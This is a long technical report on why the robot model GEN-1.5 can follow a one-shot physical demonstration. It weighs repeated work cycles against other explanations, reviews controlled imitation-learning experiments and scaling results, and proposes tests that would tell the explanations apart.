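If a worker packs one mug every six seconds, a 30-second stretch of a recording shows five mugs being packed. For each mug, the worker decides whether to wrap it, which way up to put it, which way to point the handle and which of two boxes to use. These four two-way choices give 16 ways to pack a mug. If workers in general choose either option equally often, a model that looks only at the current image faces four bits of uncertainty per mug, or 20 bits over the five.

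If this worker packs every mug the same way, a model that uses its memory still has four bits of uncertainty on the first mug, but almost none on the other four mugs. Memory still helps if the worker repeats each choice from the previous mug only 90% of the time. After the first mug, the uncertainty per choice falls from one bit to about 0.47, and the total for the five mugs is about 11.5 bits instead of 20.

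Predicting how the second mug is packed is the closest match to one-shot imitation, because the model has exactly one earlier example. If the first six seconds were replaced with a recording of someone packing a mug elsewhere, the prediction problem would be nearly the same. The model has to find the matching moment in the earlier example and produce the action that followed, adjusted to the current mug. An induction head does the simplest version of this with words.

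Even if only 1% of 500,000 hours showed work with a six-second cycle, the data would hold three million cycles. But if all of them came from one packing job, the model could memorize the job and would learn little about using examples. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning needed many different items as well as clustering. Factories probably supply much of the repetition in Generalist AI's data, and homes much of the variety, so the mixture could matter more than either source alone.

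The two hypotheses overlap, since a repeated cycle is a cluster whose items also come in the same order each time. Someone tidying a room may pick up six toys in half a minute and put each in a different place. These actions are bursty, but knowing where the first toy went does little to predict where the sixth will go. In the terms Aoyama and colleagues used for text, the repetition has high frequency but low reliability. Reliability had the larger influence on whether induction heads formed in their models, and Zipfian frequencies mattered only in borderline cases. If the same holds for movement, orderly cycles are a more likely cause than clustering alone, and the Zipfian part of the burstiness hypothesis is the weakest.

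Rare items could still affect how well the ability works once it exists. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* presents a mathematical theory in which the share of rare cases in the pretraining data helps determine how many examples a model needs and how well it retrieves the right task.

### When the scene leaves the next action open

Memory helps with the mugs, as it did with the blocks sorted into closed boxes earlier, only because the current scene doesn't determine the next action. Huang and colleagues describe a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn their order and a memory of which parts it has placed.

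Much repetitive work doesn't meet this condition because the results of earlier cycles stay in view, as when mugs are packed into an open box. Memory helps the model only in recordings where those results disappear, for instance because a conveyor belt carries off each finished box. So a count of repeated cycles would overstate how much practice the model had in using earlier examples.

The surroundings can also reveal what to do. If everyone in one warehouse wraps the mugs, a model that recognizes the warehouse from its shelves can store that rule in its weights and ignore the previous cycle. A model is more likely to learn this shortcut when it trains on the same recordings many times, as GEN-1.5 may well have done. The shortcut fails in places that appear only briefly in the data, so a long tail of rare workplaces would help in-context learning develop.

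Mistakes also create ambiguity. When a hand slips off a lid, the jar looks just as it did before the attempt, but it now makes sense to grip the lid harder or differently. A model can tell this only from the previous few seconds. According to Li Yuan, Jim Fan of Nvidia thinks that repetition and error recovery in human data are probably the key to GEN-1.5's results. Developers would lose these examples if they cut failed attempts from their recordings.

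The same condition may explain why, as Paxton observed, robot models rarely pick up the ability on their own. Many train on short episodes that each show one successful performance of one task, often with a written instruction. Such an episode contains no earlier example of the task to learn from, and the instruction specifies what to do next. Patel and colleagues found a similar problem in existing simulated benchmarks, where the scene often reveals the task and makes a demonstration unnecessary.

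### Sudden jumps, moved objects and bare hands

Natural cycles differ from physical prompts in several ways, and the hypotheses have to account for each of them.

The most obvious difference is the jump in time at the end of a physical prompt, which Generalist AI says never occurred in the model's training. When a recording includes two mugs, it shows the hand moving from one to the next. Chan and colleagues' sequences are a poor guide to the effect of an unfamiliar jump, because they consisted of unrelated images, so their networks were trained on jumps from the start.

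The repeated-cycle hypothesis could still hold across a cut if the model finds matching moments by their content, as an induction head does. It would then matter little whether a second of hand travel separated the two cycles. The training data may also contain changes that look nearly as abrupt as a cut. A camera mounted on a handheld gripper can swing from a shelf to a table in half a second, and the model has to keep track of the task through the swing. But a cut would at least briefly disrupt a model that mostly continues the last movement.

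For an ideal Bayesian predictor, the jump may not matter at all. The odds between two possible tasks, A and B, after a demonstration d and a jump j are

odds before × p(d | A) / p(d | B) × p(j | A) / p(j | B).

If the jump is equally improbable under both tasks, even one in a billion, the last ratio is 1 and the demonstration counts in full. The trouble is that in ordinary recordings a sudden change of scene may be a sign that the person has moved on to something else. In the worked example of Bayesian inference above, a demonstration raised the probability of a task from 0.2 to 0.95. If the jump suggests a 30% chance that a new activity has begun, with the old probability of 0.2, the figure drops to about

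0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.73.

This would weaken a prompt without making it useless. An easy test would be to add a second or two of natural-looking hand movement between the prompt and the live observations and see whether the robot succeeds more often.

The model's ability to handle moved objects is easier to explain. Successive cycles in real work rarely start from the same arrangement, since the worker takes the next mug from a different spot and puts it in a different slot. Failed attempts add larger changes, such as a mug that has rolled across the table. A model that copied raw movements from the last cycle would predict these recordings badly, so training favors tying the movement to the object. From a camera on the gripper, the final approach to a mug also looks much the same wherever the mug stands. The whiteboard loops were a simpler case, because each loop sat a fixed distance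 from the one before.

The repeated-cycle hypothesis has more difficulty explaining prompts from a simulator. In a natural recording, the same person handles similar objects in the same light, so the model could match one cycle to the next by superficial features such as the color of a sleeve. A simulated prompt shares none of these features with the robot's table, so the model must compare the two at a more abstract level, which its training recordings did not obviously require.

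Results from Mirchandani and colleagues offer limited reassurance. A language model solved 85 of 800 visual puzzles written as text when digits stood for the grid cells, and about 44 when randomly chosen words and word fragments did. Its ability to continue patterns thus partly survived a change of symbols, but the examples and the question in each puzzle used the same random symbols. A simulated prompt is more like a puzzle with its examples in one alphabet and its question in another.

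The simulated recording includes the gripper's movements, which may resemble real ones even if the pictures do not. A bare-handed demonstration contains no gripper movements. Recordings of a person watching a colleague do a job and then doing it themselves would be good training data for imitating bare-handed demonstrations, but the company does not say whether it has any.

Recall explains these prompts most easily, because even a crude simulated image or a pair of human hands can show that someone is opening a pouch. A model that copied the details of a movement would need a much closer match between the prompt and the robot. The success of such prompts is therefore some evidence for recall, as is the company's caution in claiming success only for some tasks. But the two explanations can be combined. Practice with repeated cycles may have taught the model to consult earlier input, while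 stored skills may supply most of what it does next.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Nobody has published a test of either hypothesis on GEN-1.5. Patel and colleagues observe that industrial reports, including those on GEN-1.5 and Skild AI's S1, show that robots can follow demonstrations, but that the reports do not isolate what makes this possible. Researchers have run versions of several of the necessary experiments on language models.

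The most direct experiment is to remove the repeated cycles from the training data. Aoyama and colleagues did this with text. They varied the share of passages that contained a repeated word pair and kept passage length and batch size fixed. With fewer such passages, the induction heads were weaker, and with only 30% they did not form. For a robot model, dropping repetitive recordings would also drop most of the factory recordings, which might itself cause any loss of ability. A fairer test would keep all the recordings but cut them into training stretches that never contain the same task twice. A comparison model would train on stretches of the same lengths, cut at random.

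Another eight-month run would be expensive, and a small model might not acquire the ability even if trained on all the same data. It would be cheaper to continue training two copies of the finished GEN-1.5, one on stretches without repeats and the other on ordinary stretches. If the ability faded in the first copy, as in-context learning does in some small networks, but not in the second, repetition would at least be necessary to maintain it.

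Training on shorter stretches would also test this idea. A ten-second stretch can hold two complete three-second cycles but not two complete eight-second ones, so the repeated-cycle hypothesis predicts that the model would get less practice with slow tasks. But a ten-second window also leaves no room for a long prompt, so the comparison with the 30-second model would have to use prompts of about three seconds.

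Generalist AI could measure burstiness without training a model. It could divide its recordings into three-second clips, group them by similar movement, and count how often a group recurs within 30 seconds. If a group makes up 1% of all clips, chance alone would put another member among the nine other clips in a 30-second stretch about 9% of the time. A rate of 60% would be strong clustering. The company could also measure reliability by counting how often the same movement follows when a group recurs. The results would depend on how similar clips must be to share a group. If every reach counts as the same movement, everything looks bursty, and if only near-identical reaches do, almost nothing recurs. Even a clear result would show only that the data have the right statistics, not that they caused the ability.

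Saved copies of the model could provide better evidence about the cause, and without a robot. Researchers would take held-out recordings of repetitive work and measure how well each copy predicts the actions in a late cycle under four conditions:

- with the real earlier cycles in its window
- with those cycles removed
- with a cycle of the same task from another recording in their place
- with a cycle of a different task from another recording

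The gap between the first two conditions measures how much the model gains from natural repetition, and the gap between the last two measures the gain from the content of an inserted demonstration. If the repeated-cycle hypothesis is right, the gain from natural repetition should appear in training before the gain from inserted demonstrations, or at the same time. The opposite order would be hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

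Finally, researchers could inspect GEN-1.5's attention, as Patel and colleagues did with their own policy, though the company has not confirmed that the model uses attention. They could check whether the same attention heads link the second mug to the first in a natural recording and link the robot's attempt to a physical prompt. Heavy attention to a moment does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers would also need to switch those heads off. If the model then lost its gain from natural cycles but followed physical prompts as well as before, that would be strong evidence against the repeated-cycle hypothesis.

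## What training conditions produce the ability in controlled robot experiments?

Nobody outside Generalist AI can rerun GEN-1.5's pretraining, but academic groups can train small policies many times and change one condition at a time. In the most thorough study of this kind, led by Stanford, Patel and colleagues found that the number of different tasks in the training data matters more than the number of demonstrations of each. Other experiments suggest that the ability also depends on whether the scene alone reveals the task and on how the model stores its history. All of these groups matched demonstrations by task in training, so their results don't show whether a model can acquire the ability without this matching.

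### Copying a drawing from one demonstration

The Stanford model, Behavior Prompting Policy, cuts a demonstration into chunks that typically last one second. Each chunk combines one camera image, the robot's position at that moment and all the movements up to the next chunk. An attention network with 57 million weights compares the robot's current observation with the chunks and extracts what is relevant. A second network, with 151 million weights, then generates a short movement by diffusion, starting from random noise and refining it in 16 steps.

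At each training step, a program picks one demonstration as the prompt, and the policy predicts actions at random moments in other demonstrations of the same task. The layouts differ between demonstrations, as in the block-stacking experiments by Duan and colleagues. No label links a moment in the prompt to the matching moment in another demonstration, but the policy learns to find these matches because doing so reduces its error.

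The researchers chose drawing because they could generate thousands of drawing tasks. A program made 2,000 figures, each by joining up to six parts such as lines, curves and ovals, and produced five demonstrations of each figure with the board at varying angles. For the test, people drew 50 new figures. The policy received one demonstration of a figure and had to draw that figure on a board at a different angle.

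The drawings were scored by Chamfer distance, the average distance from the points in one drawing to the nearest points in the other. The policy's error on new figures was 3.43 pixels. A comparison policy that received a picture of the finished figure instead of a demonstration had an error of roughly 18 pixels, about five times as large. It had trained on the same 2,000 figures and could draw those well. So a wide range of training tasks wasn't enough. The prompt also had to show how to make the strokes.

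The researchers repeated the test with a real arm holding a marker, after training on 1,000 figures. Giving the arm a demonstration instead of a picture reduced the error on new figures by 47.9%. This probably understates the difference, because with only a picture, the arm often drew scribbles that looked nothing like the target but still got middling Chamfer scores for covering the right part of the board.

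### More tasks or more demonstrations of each?

To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Patel and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and divided it among more or fewer figures. Policies trained on many figures, with a few demonstrations of each, copied new figures better than policies trained on few figures.

Based on the number of training pairs, one would have expected the opposite. The policy trains on pairs made up of a prompt and another demonstration of the same figure. With 2,000 figures and five demonstrations of each, there are 2,000 × 5 × 4 = 40,000 pairs. Dividing the same 10,000 demonstrations among 500 figures would give 500 × 20 × 19 = 190,000, nearly five times as many.

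A likely reason is that memorizing competes with generalizing, as researchers have found in small sequence models. When trained on few figures, a policy can lower its error by recognizing the figure in the prompt and drawing it from memory, but this doesn't help it draw a new one. Adding figures makes memorizing harder without making it harder to follow the strokes in a prompt. The drawing results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

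The training figures also had to be complex enough. Policies trained only on figures with one to three parts did poorly on complex new ones. Training only on figures with four to six parts worked best, but it required many more demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

### Bowls, stoves and sweaters

Drawing suits this method unusually well because the path of the pen is the whole task. The researchers also extended LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, to well over a hundred tasks in the same scene. In one test, the robot had to move one of two identical bowls to one of nine places. Training included every starting place and every destination but left out ten combinations of the two. In another test, the robot had to do two familiar steps in a new sequence, such as turning on the stove and then putting the bowl on it.

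A demonstration improved success on the new bowl tasks by 13.2% and on the two-step tasks by up to 20.8%, compared with a written instruction that named every step. Patel and colleagues argue that the demonstration helped because it also showed where to grasp and how one step leads to the next. But all the movements were familiar, and the researchers found no evidence on the tabletop that the policy could learn an entirely new kind of movement from one demonstration.

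The two-step tasks were harder when the training data had no examples of the second step starting from a scene where the first was already done. Continuous recordings like Generalist AI's should contain many such scenes, because people rarely reset a room between jobs.

In the sweater-folding test described earlier, which had only three tasks, written instructions worked better than demonstrations. A shortage of recordings probably wasn't the cause, because the researchers had collected about 150 full demonstrations of each fold and about 1,000 corrections of errors. They suspect that the policy learned accidental cues, such as a background that appeared more often with one fold. The result is only weak evidence about task diversity, because they did not train a version on many folds and because folding sweaters differs from drawing in much more than the number of tasks.

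### What the policy takes from a demonstration

The policy uses the images in its prompt to find its place in the demonstration and the recorded movements to choose its next movement. It was worse at copying new figures when the prompt kept fewer than one image per second or left out the movements. Small flaws did less harm. Slowing the demonstration by a factor of 1.25 raised the error by 5.9%, and adding five pixels of jitter raised it by 7.4%. Pauses did more harm than these, perhaps because they fill the prompt with chunks that look the same.

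The researchers also interfered partway through a drawing by restoring the board to its state three seconds earlier. Behavior Prompting Policy's error rose from 3.35 to 8.83 pixels, while the error of ICRT, an earlier system, rose from 5.07 to 15.54. ICRT keeps its entire attempt in its input, so its history included strokes that were no longer on the board, whereas Behavior Prompting Policy keeps only a short stretch of its own past.

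GEN-1.5 can hold up to 27 seconds of its own activity alongside a short prompt, so it might have the same weakness when someone undoes its work. But its training data include mistakes and recoveries, which may have led it to rely more on the current scene than on its memory.

### When the scene gives the task away

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced ICRT, a transformer that controls a real robot arm, in *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*. They trained it on sequences of up to about five demonstrations of the same task, with the first one or more serving as the prompt. They tested it on 12 new tasks that involved either poking an object or placing it in a container. The movements were familiar, but half of the tasks used objects absent from training.

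The training data made a large difference:

| Training | Placing | Poking |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 recordings from DROID | 0% | 0% |
| 1,098 recordings of the group's own | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| DROID first, then the group's own | 65.0% | 93.3% |
| The same, but also predicting the actions in the prompt | 21.7% | 23.3% |

DROID is a large public collection of robot demonstrations from many institutions. Fu and colleagues point out that many of its scenes allow only one task, so a model can learn to act on the scene and ignore the prompt. In their own recordings, every scene allowed several tasks, so the model could not tell from the scene alone what to do next, as with the blocks sorted into closed boxes.

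However, this explanation alone doesn't account for the zeros in the first row. The easiest trials had only one object, and picking it up earned half the points for a placing task, so a competent policy should have scored something even if it ignored its prompt. The policy trained on DROID scored nothing in 60 attempts, so it probably also lacked the motor skill to work at this table. A cleaner test would compare two training sets that use the same table and objects, one with a single possible task per scene and the other with several.

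The last row matters more for GEN-1.5. ICRT's training normally counts errors only in the actions after the prompt. When the researchers also counted errors within the prompt, success fell by more than half. They suspect this forced the model to guess a task from the scene alone, which may have taught it to ignore the prompt.

Stream training normally includes every predicted action in the loss, because no part of a recording is marked as a demonstration. If the ICRT result held at every scale, GEN-1.5 should be poor at following prompts. But GPT-3 was trained to predict all of its text, including passages that could serve as examples for later text, and it still learned to use examples. ICRT's training set covered only 29 tasks, and each percentage in the table comes from 30 attempts. The harm from including demonstration actions in the loss might shrink as the number of tasks grows, which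 the Stanford drawing benchmark could test with few resources.

### A longer memory

*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) gave an Nvidia robot model a memory of 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes. The model stores its history in a small internal network whose weights change as the robot works and reset before each new attempt. The model's other weights stay fixed. This puts the method somewhere between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

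In the one-shot test, a person assembled a toy electrical circuit by hand while the robot stayed idle, then the robot tried to build the same one. The researchers had trained the model on 20 circuits, each paired with 5 to 20 videos of people building it. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build. The robot succeeded in six of ten trials with circuits that were not in its training data.

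A version with a different kind of memory failed all ten trials, often because it chose the wrong parts or the wrong order. It had received the same paired training, so the ability also required a memory from which the model could retrieve the details of the video. Ten trials are few, but a difference of six successes to none is unlikely to be luck.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the length of the context during pretraining. The average score on three long assembly tasks rose from 43.9% with 1,000 time steps to 71.5% with 8,000. The shorter context covers about half a minute, the same as GEN-1.5's window. But these tasks mainly tested whether the robot could keep track of a long task. The researchers did not measure one-shot imitation at each length, so the gain doesn't show that a longer context makes a model better at following demonstrations.

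More history can even lower performance. When the researchers gave the original Nvidia model one earlier camera frame as well as the current one, its score at assembling a toy car fell from 57% to 39.5%. They attribute this partly to the model relying on accidental patterns in the history.

### New tasks after training on 15 to 45

The circuits in that test were new arrangements of familiar parts. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem. They trained nine existing models, in 15 variants, on 15, 30 or 45 tasks that both people and robots had performed. They then tested the models, without further training, on five simpler tasks whose objects and layouts were absent from the training tasks. For each task, the models received a video of a person doing it or a written description of that video.

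In simulation, the best variant succeeded in 13% of attempts, and adding training tasks brought no clear improvement. On real robots, the three models that received the video itself all improved with more training tasks. The best of them, XSkill, went from 24% with 15 tasks to 33% with 45. The fourth model, which received only the description, stayed at about 4%. The statement in the paper's abstract that every model falls below 13% on unseen tasks applies only to the simulated results.

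The models did use the videos. Zhou and colleagues tested this on training tasks by keeping the scene the same and replacing the correct video with one of a different task. One model's success at the original task fell from 67% to 3% when the new video showed a similar task, and to zero when it showed an unrelated one. The models had learned to use a video to choose among their training tasks, but they could rarely follow a video of a new task.

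Another model completed the original task in 81% of attempts with the right video and still completed it in about 30% with the wrong one. In those 30%, the scene and the model's learned behavior were enough. GEN-1.5 may also sometimes succeed without using the demonstration, so the lack of a test without one is an important gap.

The scores may have been lower because the prompts showed human hands, which creates the embodiment gap described earlier, and because the Imitator Game team trained only the part of each model that generates actions and left the part that interprets the video or its description fixed. Patel and colleagues note that videos of human hands are easier to collect than robot demonstrations, and they list a system from Rhoda AI among those that use them.

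More training tasks did make the models easier to fine-tune. When fine-tuned on ten demonstrations of each new task, 14 of the 15 simulated variants did better after pretraining on 45 tasks than after pretraining on 15. A model can therefore become easier to fine-tune while remaining poor at imitation without weight updates. GEN-1.5 needed fewer gradient steps as its pretraining went on, but these results suggest that this trend need not lead to one-shot imitation.

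### Does a robot model need specific training?

Paxton considers a demonstration on the same hardware a nearly perfect way to specify a task. A written or spoken instruction to put away the groceries leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face. But he thinks robot models usually need specific training before they can use such a demonstration.

The controlled experiments are consistent with this view, because every success in them followed paired training. But they can't confirm it, because none of the groups tested a large model trained only on continuous recordings. Most robot models could not have developed the ability, because their memory is too short to hold a demonstration of several seconds. Jiang and colleagues report that most leading models receive only the current observation or a few consecutive ones, typically two to eight. Their failure to learn in context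 is therefore weak evidence of how a model with a longer memory would behave.

GEN-1.5, which has a 30-second memory, is the reported exception. RoboTTT could provide a second case. It was pretrained on long stretches of robot and human activity before its paired training on circuits. Giving the model a demonstration between the two stages would show whether it had already learned to imitate from long-context pretraining.

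### From small paired experiments to GEN-1.5

A model of any size should need training scenes that allow more than one next action. Task diversity probably helps at any size too, but the number of tasks required does not carry over from these experiments. After training on twenty circuits, RoboTTT could build new ones in six of ten trials, because the new circuits used the same parts. Zhou and colleagues' 45 training tasks were far too few for unfamiliar tasks with unfamiliar objects. The required variety seems to depend on how much the new task differs from the training tasks, which nobody has measured for GEN-1.5.

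Tasks that give the policy practice in using a demonstration are also harder to count in continuous recordings, and they could be far fewer than the total in the data. In paired training, every task provides this practice, because the program always supplies a second recording. In stream training, a task does so mainly when it recurs within the model's memory. A job that someone does once a day may teach GEN-1.5 how to move, but the model has no earlier example in memory to follow.

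Large-scale pretraining may make up for this by supplying motor skill. Huang and colleagues distinguish a robot's general ability to move and handle objects from its ability to learn through teaching. Small policies must learn both from a few thousand recordings. GEN-1.5 had far more practice at handling objects, so even a modest ability to infer a task from a demonstration might produce many successes. If so, its 59% success rate on simple tasks is a poor measure of how well it learns from teaching.

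The paired experiments are least informative about the abrupt cut between a physical prompt and the robot's own scene, because their policies were trained throughout on switching from one recording to another. According to Generalist AI, GEN-1.5 had no such training.

The drawing benchmark could help here because it is public. A program could generate continuous recordings in which a simulated pen draws each figure twice in a row, at different board angles. One policy would train on these recordings and another on recordings without repeats, with nothing marked as a demonstration in either set. Both policies would need a longer memory than Behavior Prompting Policy has, but ICRT's design would be sufficient. The researchers would then give each policy a demonstration of a new figure, followed by an abrupt cut.

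If only the policy trained on repeats could copy the figure, repetition in ordinary recordings would be enough to produce the ability on a small scale. If neither policy could, GEN-1.5's success would more likely depend on its size, its much broader data or some part of its training that the company hasn't described. Training the original drawing policy took 27 hours on four graphics processors, so a university laboratory could run this comparison several times.

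## What does the result imply for scaling up robot pretraining?

Generalist AI treats GEN-1.5 as a reason to keep pretraining on more data, arguing that after enough pretraining, teaching a robot a new task takes almost no effort. GEN-1.5's results support the weaker claim that more pretraining reduces the data a robot needs for a reasonable first attempt. They don't show how one-shot success grows with pretraining data. The best curve showing this relationship comes from Skild AI's S1, a model trained specifically to follow demonstrations. In Skild's study, success on unfamiliar tasks depended heavily on whether the model received a video or a written instruction.

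### From GEN-0 to GEN-1

The argument goes back to November 2025 and Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the announcement of a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of recordings. The company pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of this data and then fine-tuned each copy on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. Copies with more pretraining predicted the next action better on all 16 sets. The company summarized the trend with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data behind it:

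L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the prediction error after fine-tuning, D is the number of action sequences in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The exponent α determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error by a given factor. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data with α = 0.3 and about 1,000 times as much with α = 0.1.

In this formula, every doubling of the data lowers the error by the same percentage, so there is no threshold. The formula also has no floor, but the actual error must eventually stop falling because nobody's movements are perfectly predictable.

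Generalist reported a threshold in model size. Models with one billion weights stopped improving early in pretraining, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. The company compares the smaller models' plateau to ossification, in which an overloaded network can no longer absorb new data. It calls the threshold a "phase transition", but the gap between one and six billion weights is wide, so the change could be gradual.

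Models with lower prediction error also performed better on real robots. In blind comparisons, more pretraining raised success rates after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data.

Five months later, the company had over 500,000 hours of recordings and announced GEN-1. Generalist AI compared three models on three tasks:

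| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for pretraining, because the comparison is between GEN-0 and an untrained copy of itself. The rise from 64% to 99% could have several causes. Besides adding data and computing power, the company had GEN-1 learn from its own attempts, gave it human guidance and changed how it generates actions. The company also says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

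Generalist AI says it pretrained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without robot data, using recordings from devices that people wore, so GEN-1's first robot data came during fine-tuning. The company doesn't say whether this also holds for GEN-1.5. If it does, a robot that follows a physical prompt is running a policy that was never trained on robot data, which would make a 59% success rate considerably more impressive.

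### A threshold without a curve

During GEN-1.5's pretraining, prediction error kept falling and new tasks needed fewer and fewer gradient steps. Generalist AI concludes that "past a certain threshold of pretraining, the cost of adaptation becomes negligible", but doesn't say where the threshold lies. It has published a curve of prediction error, but not one of one-shot success against hours of data, computing power or training time.

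The claim also depends on how reliable the robot has to be. GEN-1 reached 99% success with an hour of robot data per task, while GEN-1.5 reached 59% with a few seconds of data, on tasks that were mostly shorter. A first attempt now requires very little data, but Generalist AI has not reported how much GEN-1.5 needs to reach 99% on any task. A fairer measure of progress would be the amount of data each model needs to fold boxes with, say, 95% success. The company made a similar comparison for the previous generation and found that GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests with a tenth of the task data and fine-tuning steps.

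The company could roughly plot one-shot success against hours of pretraining data by giving the same physical prompts to its older models. GEN-0 had 270,000 hours of data and GEN-1 had at least 500,000. In November 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that pace it would have had nearly 700,000 by August 2026. The test would work only if the older models' memory is long enough to hold a demonstration, and the company hasn't disclosed how long it is. The three models also differ in design, so copies of GEN-1.5 saved at different points in pretraining would give a cleaner comparison.

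### Skild AI's curve for S1

Skild AI trained two kinds of policy on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of its recordings. One learned each task from a video demonstration in its prompt, and the other from a written instruction. Both used the same data, the same amount of compute and the same network, except for the part that reads the prompt. The company tested both on tasks in the training data and on tasks outside it.

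On the unfamiliar tasks, more data helped the policy given a video much more than the one given an instruction. After 100,000 hours of data, the policy scored 66% with a video and 9% with an instruction. Skild AI thinks the video helped because a demonstration shows new movements, such as flipping a pancake, and the order in which to combine familiar ones. An instruction can convey these only if the model has already learned which movements the words refer to.

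On familiar tasks, the policy given a written instruction did better at first, scoring 53% after 1,000 hours of training data, compared with 43% for the policy given a video. A video contains far more detail than a sentence, and Skild AI suggests that a model with little training data can rely on the wrong details. As the data grew, the policy given a video overtook the other.

These scores are averages over individual steps, and a person intervened whenever the robot failed so that it could attempt the next step. This is a sensible way to measure skill, since an early mistake would otherwise leave the later steps untested, but it is a weaker measure of how often the robot finishes a job alone. If every step succeeded 66% of the time and one failure ended the attempt, a five-step task would succeed about one time in eight. S1 can retry a failed step, which would improve those odds. Skild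 AI also shows videos of S1 completing unfamiliar tasks with dozens of steps, but gives no success rate for whole tasks.

For the same reason, S1's score of 66% doesn't show that it is better than GEN-1.5, which scored 59%. GEN-1.5's score counts whole tasks, although those tasks are short enough to resemble Skild AI's steps. The two companies also used different tasks, and most of GEN-1.5's tasks were probably familiar from its pretraining.

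Skild AI also fine-tuned the policy prompted with instructions, using up to 2,000 demonstrations of new tasks. By interpolating between the amounts it tested, it estimates that this policy needed about 380 demonstrations to match the 66% that S1 achieved with one video. If each demonstration takes two minutes, 380 of them take almost 13 hours. That figure of 380 measures S1's advantage over a policy that started at 9%. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned policy reached 86%. Skild AI didn't report results from fine-tuning the policy prompted with videos, which would matter to a customer who needs more than 66%.

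Skild AI published a timeline for one task, potting a plant. Staff spent 22 minutes setting up the scene, then started recording, and the robot began the task 11 minutes later. The Rundown AI points out that nobody has measured how much such speed saves in an actual deployment, and that the large investment comes earlier, in pretraining.

### Why an ability can appear suddenly

Li Yuan reports that GEN-1.5 gave Ted Xiao the impression of a sudden jump in ability. Smooth improvement in the underlying skill can produce such a jump. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the attempt, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ:

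| Success per step | Five-step task | Twenty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A robot whose success per step rises steadily from 50% to 90% will seem unable to do a five-step task for much of that time and then become fairly good at it. On a twenty-step task, it will still look poor at 90%.

Researchers have argued over this effect in language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3's accuracy stayed near zero in smaller models and jumped at 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues noted that strict scoring might hide gradual progress,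 but they doubted that it explained every case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the stronger argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). An arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so if each digit is right with probability p, accuracy on n-digit answers is roughly pⁿ. When they scored GPT-3's answers by how far they were from the correct ones, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that over 90% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of language tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

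Du, Zeng and colleagues later defended a version of the threshold in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that on some tests models performed no better than chance until their prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes improved at about the same error, so the error predicted the ability better than size did. If robot models behave similarly, Generalist AI's threshold would be a level of prediction error rather than a number of hours, and a company with better data could reach it sooner.

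GEN-1.5's tasks are short, but even to open a zip the robot has to hold the pouch, find the pull, grip it and draw it along without letting go. If each of these four parts succeeds half the time, the pouch opens in 6% of attempts. At 88% each, it opens in 60%. Ordinary improvement in motor skill could therefore have taken the robot from almost always failing to roughly its published success rate. Skild AI scores each step separately, which removes much of this compounding, though each step still consists of smaller movements.

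The ability to use the demonstration may still have appeared abruptly, as induction heads do in small language models. To find out, Generalist AI would have to test copies of the model saved during pretraining, scoring whether each copy chose the right task separately from how well it carried the task out. GEN-1.5's ability is emergent in the sense that nobody set out to train it, but we don't know whether it is also emergent in the sense used by Wei and colleagues, because no results for smaller or earlier models are public.

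### What is pretraining for?

Skild AI believes that the main purpose of robot pretraining, and perhaps the only one, is in-context learning. It argues that once a developer has enough demonstrations of a task, a policy trained from scratch can do as well as a fine-tuned large model. Pretraining would then be worthwhile only if it let the developer skip collecting those demonstrations.

The paper Skild AI cites to support this doesn't test it. *FACTR 2* (Oh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using force measurements in policies trained on 250 demonstrations of each of five delicate tasks, such as fitting belts around pulleys. The part of the network that generates actions was trained from scratch, and the best versions completed about 80% of the stages in a task on average. But none of the policies tested was a pretrained robot model, and they used an image encoder that had already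 been pretrained at large scale.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares four kinds of policy trained to put a green ball into a basket with a cheap robot arm. One was π0.5, a pretrained model from Physical Intelligence, and another was ACT, a much smaller network with no earlier robot training. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts and ACT in one. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40, while π0.5 stayed near 70%. Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, so ACT overtook the larger model with less than half an hour of recordings.

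The size of ACT's final lead is uncertain because Cowling used one task and a fixed number of training steps, and π0.5 might have improved with longer fine-tuning. π0.5's results also depended heavily on how it was fine-tuned. It succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts after fine-tuning of the entire part that generates actions, but in only 4 of 110 after fine-tuning that changed less than 0.1% of the weights.

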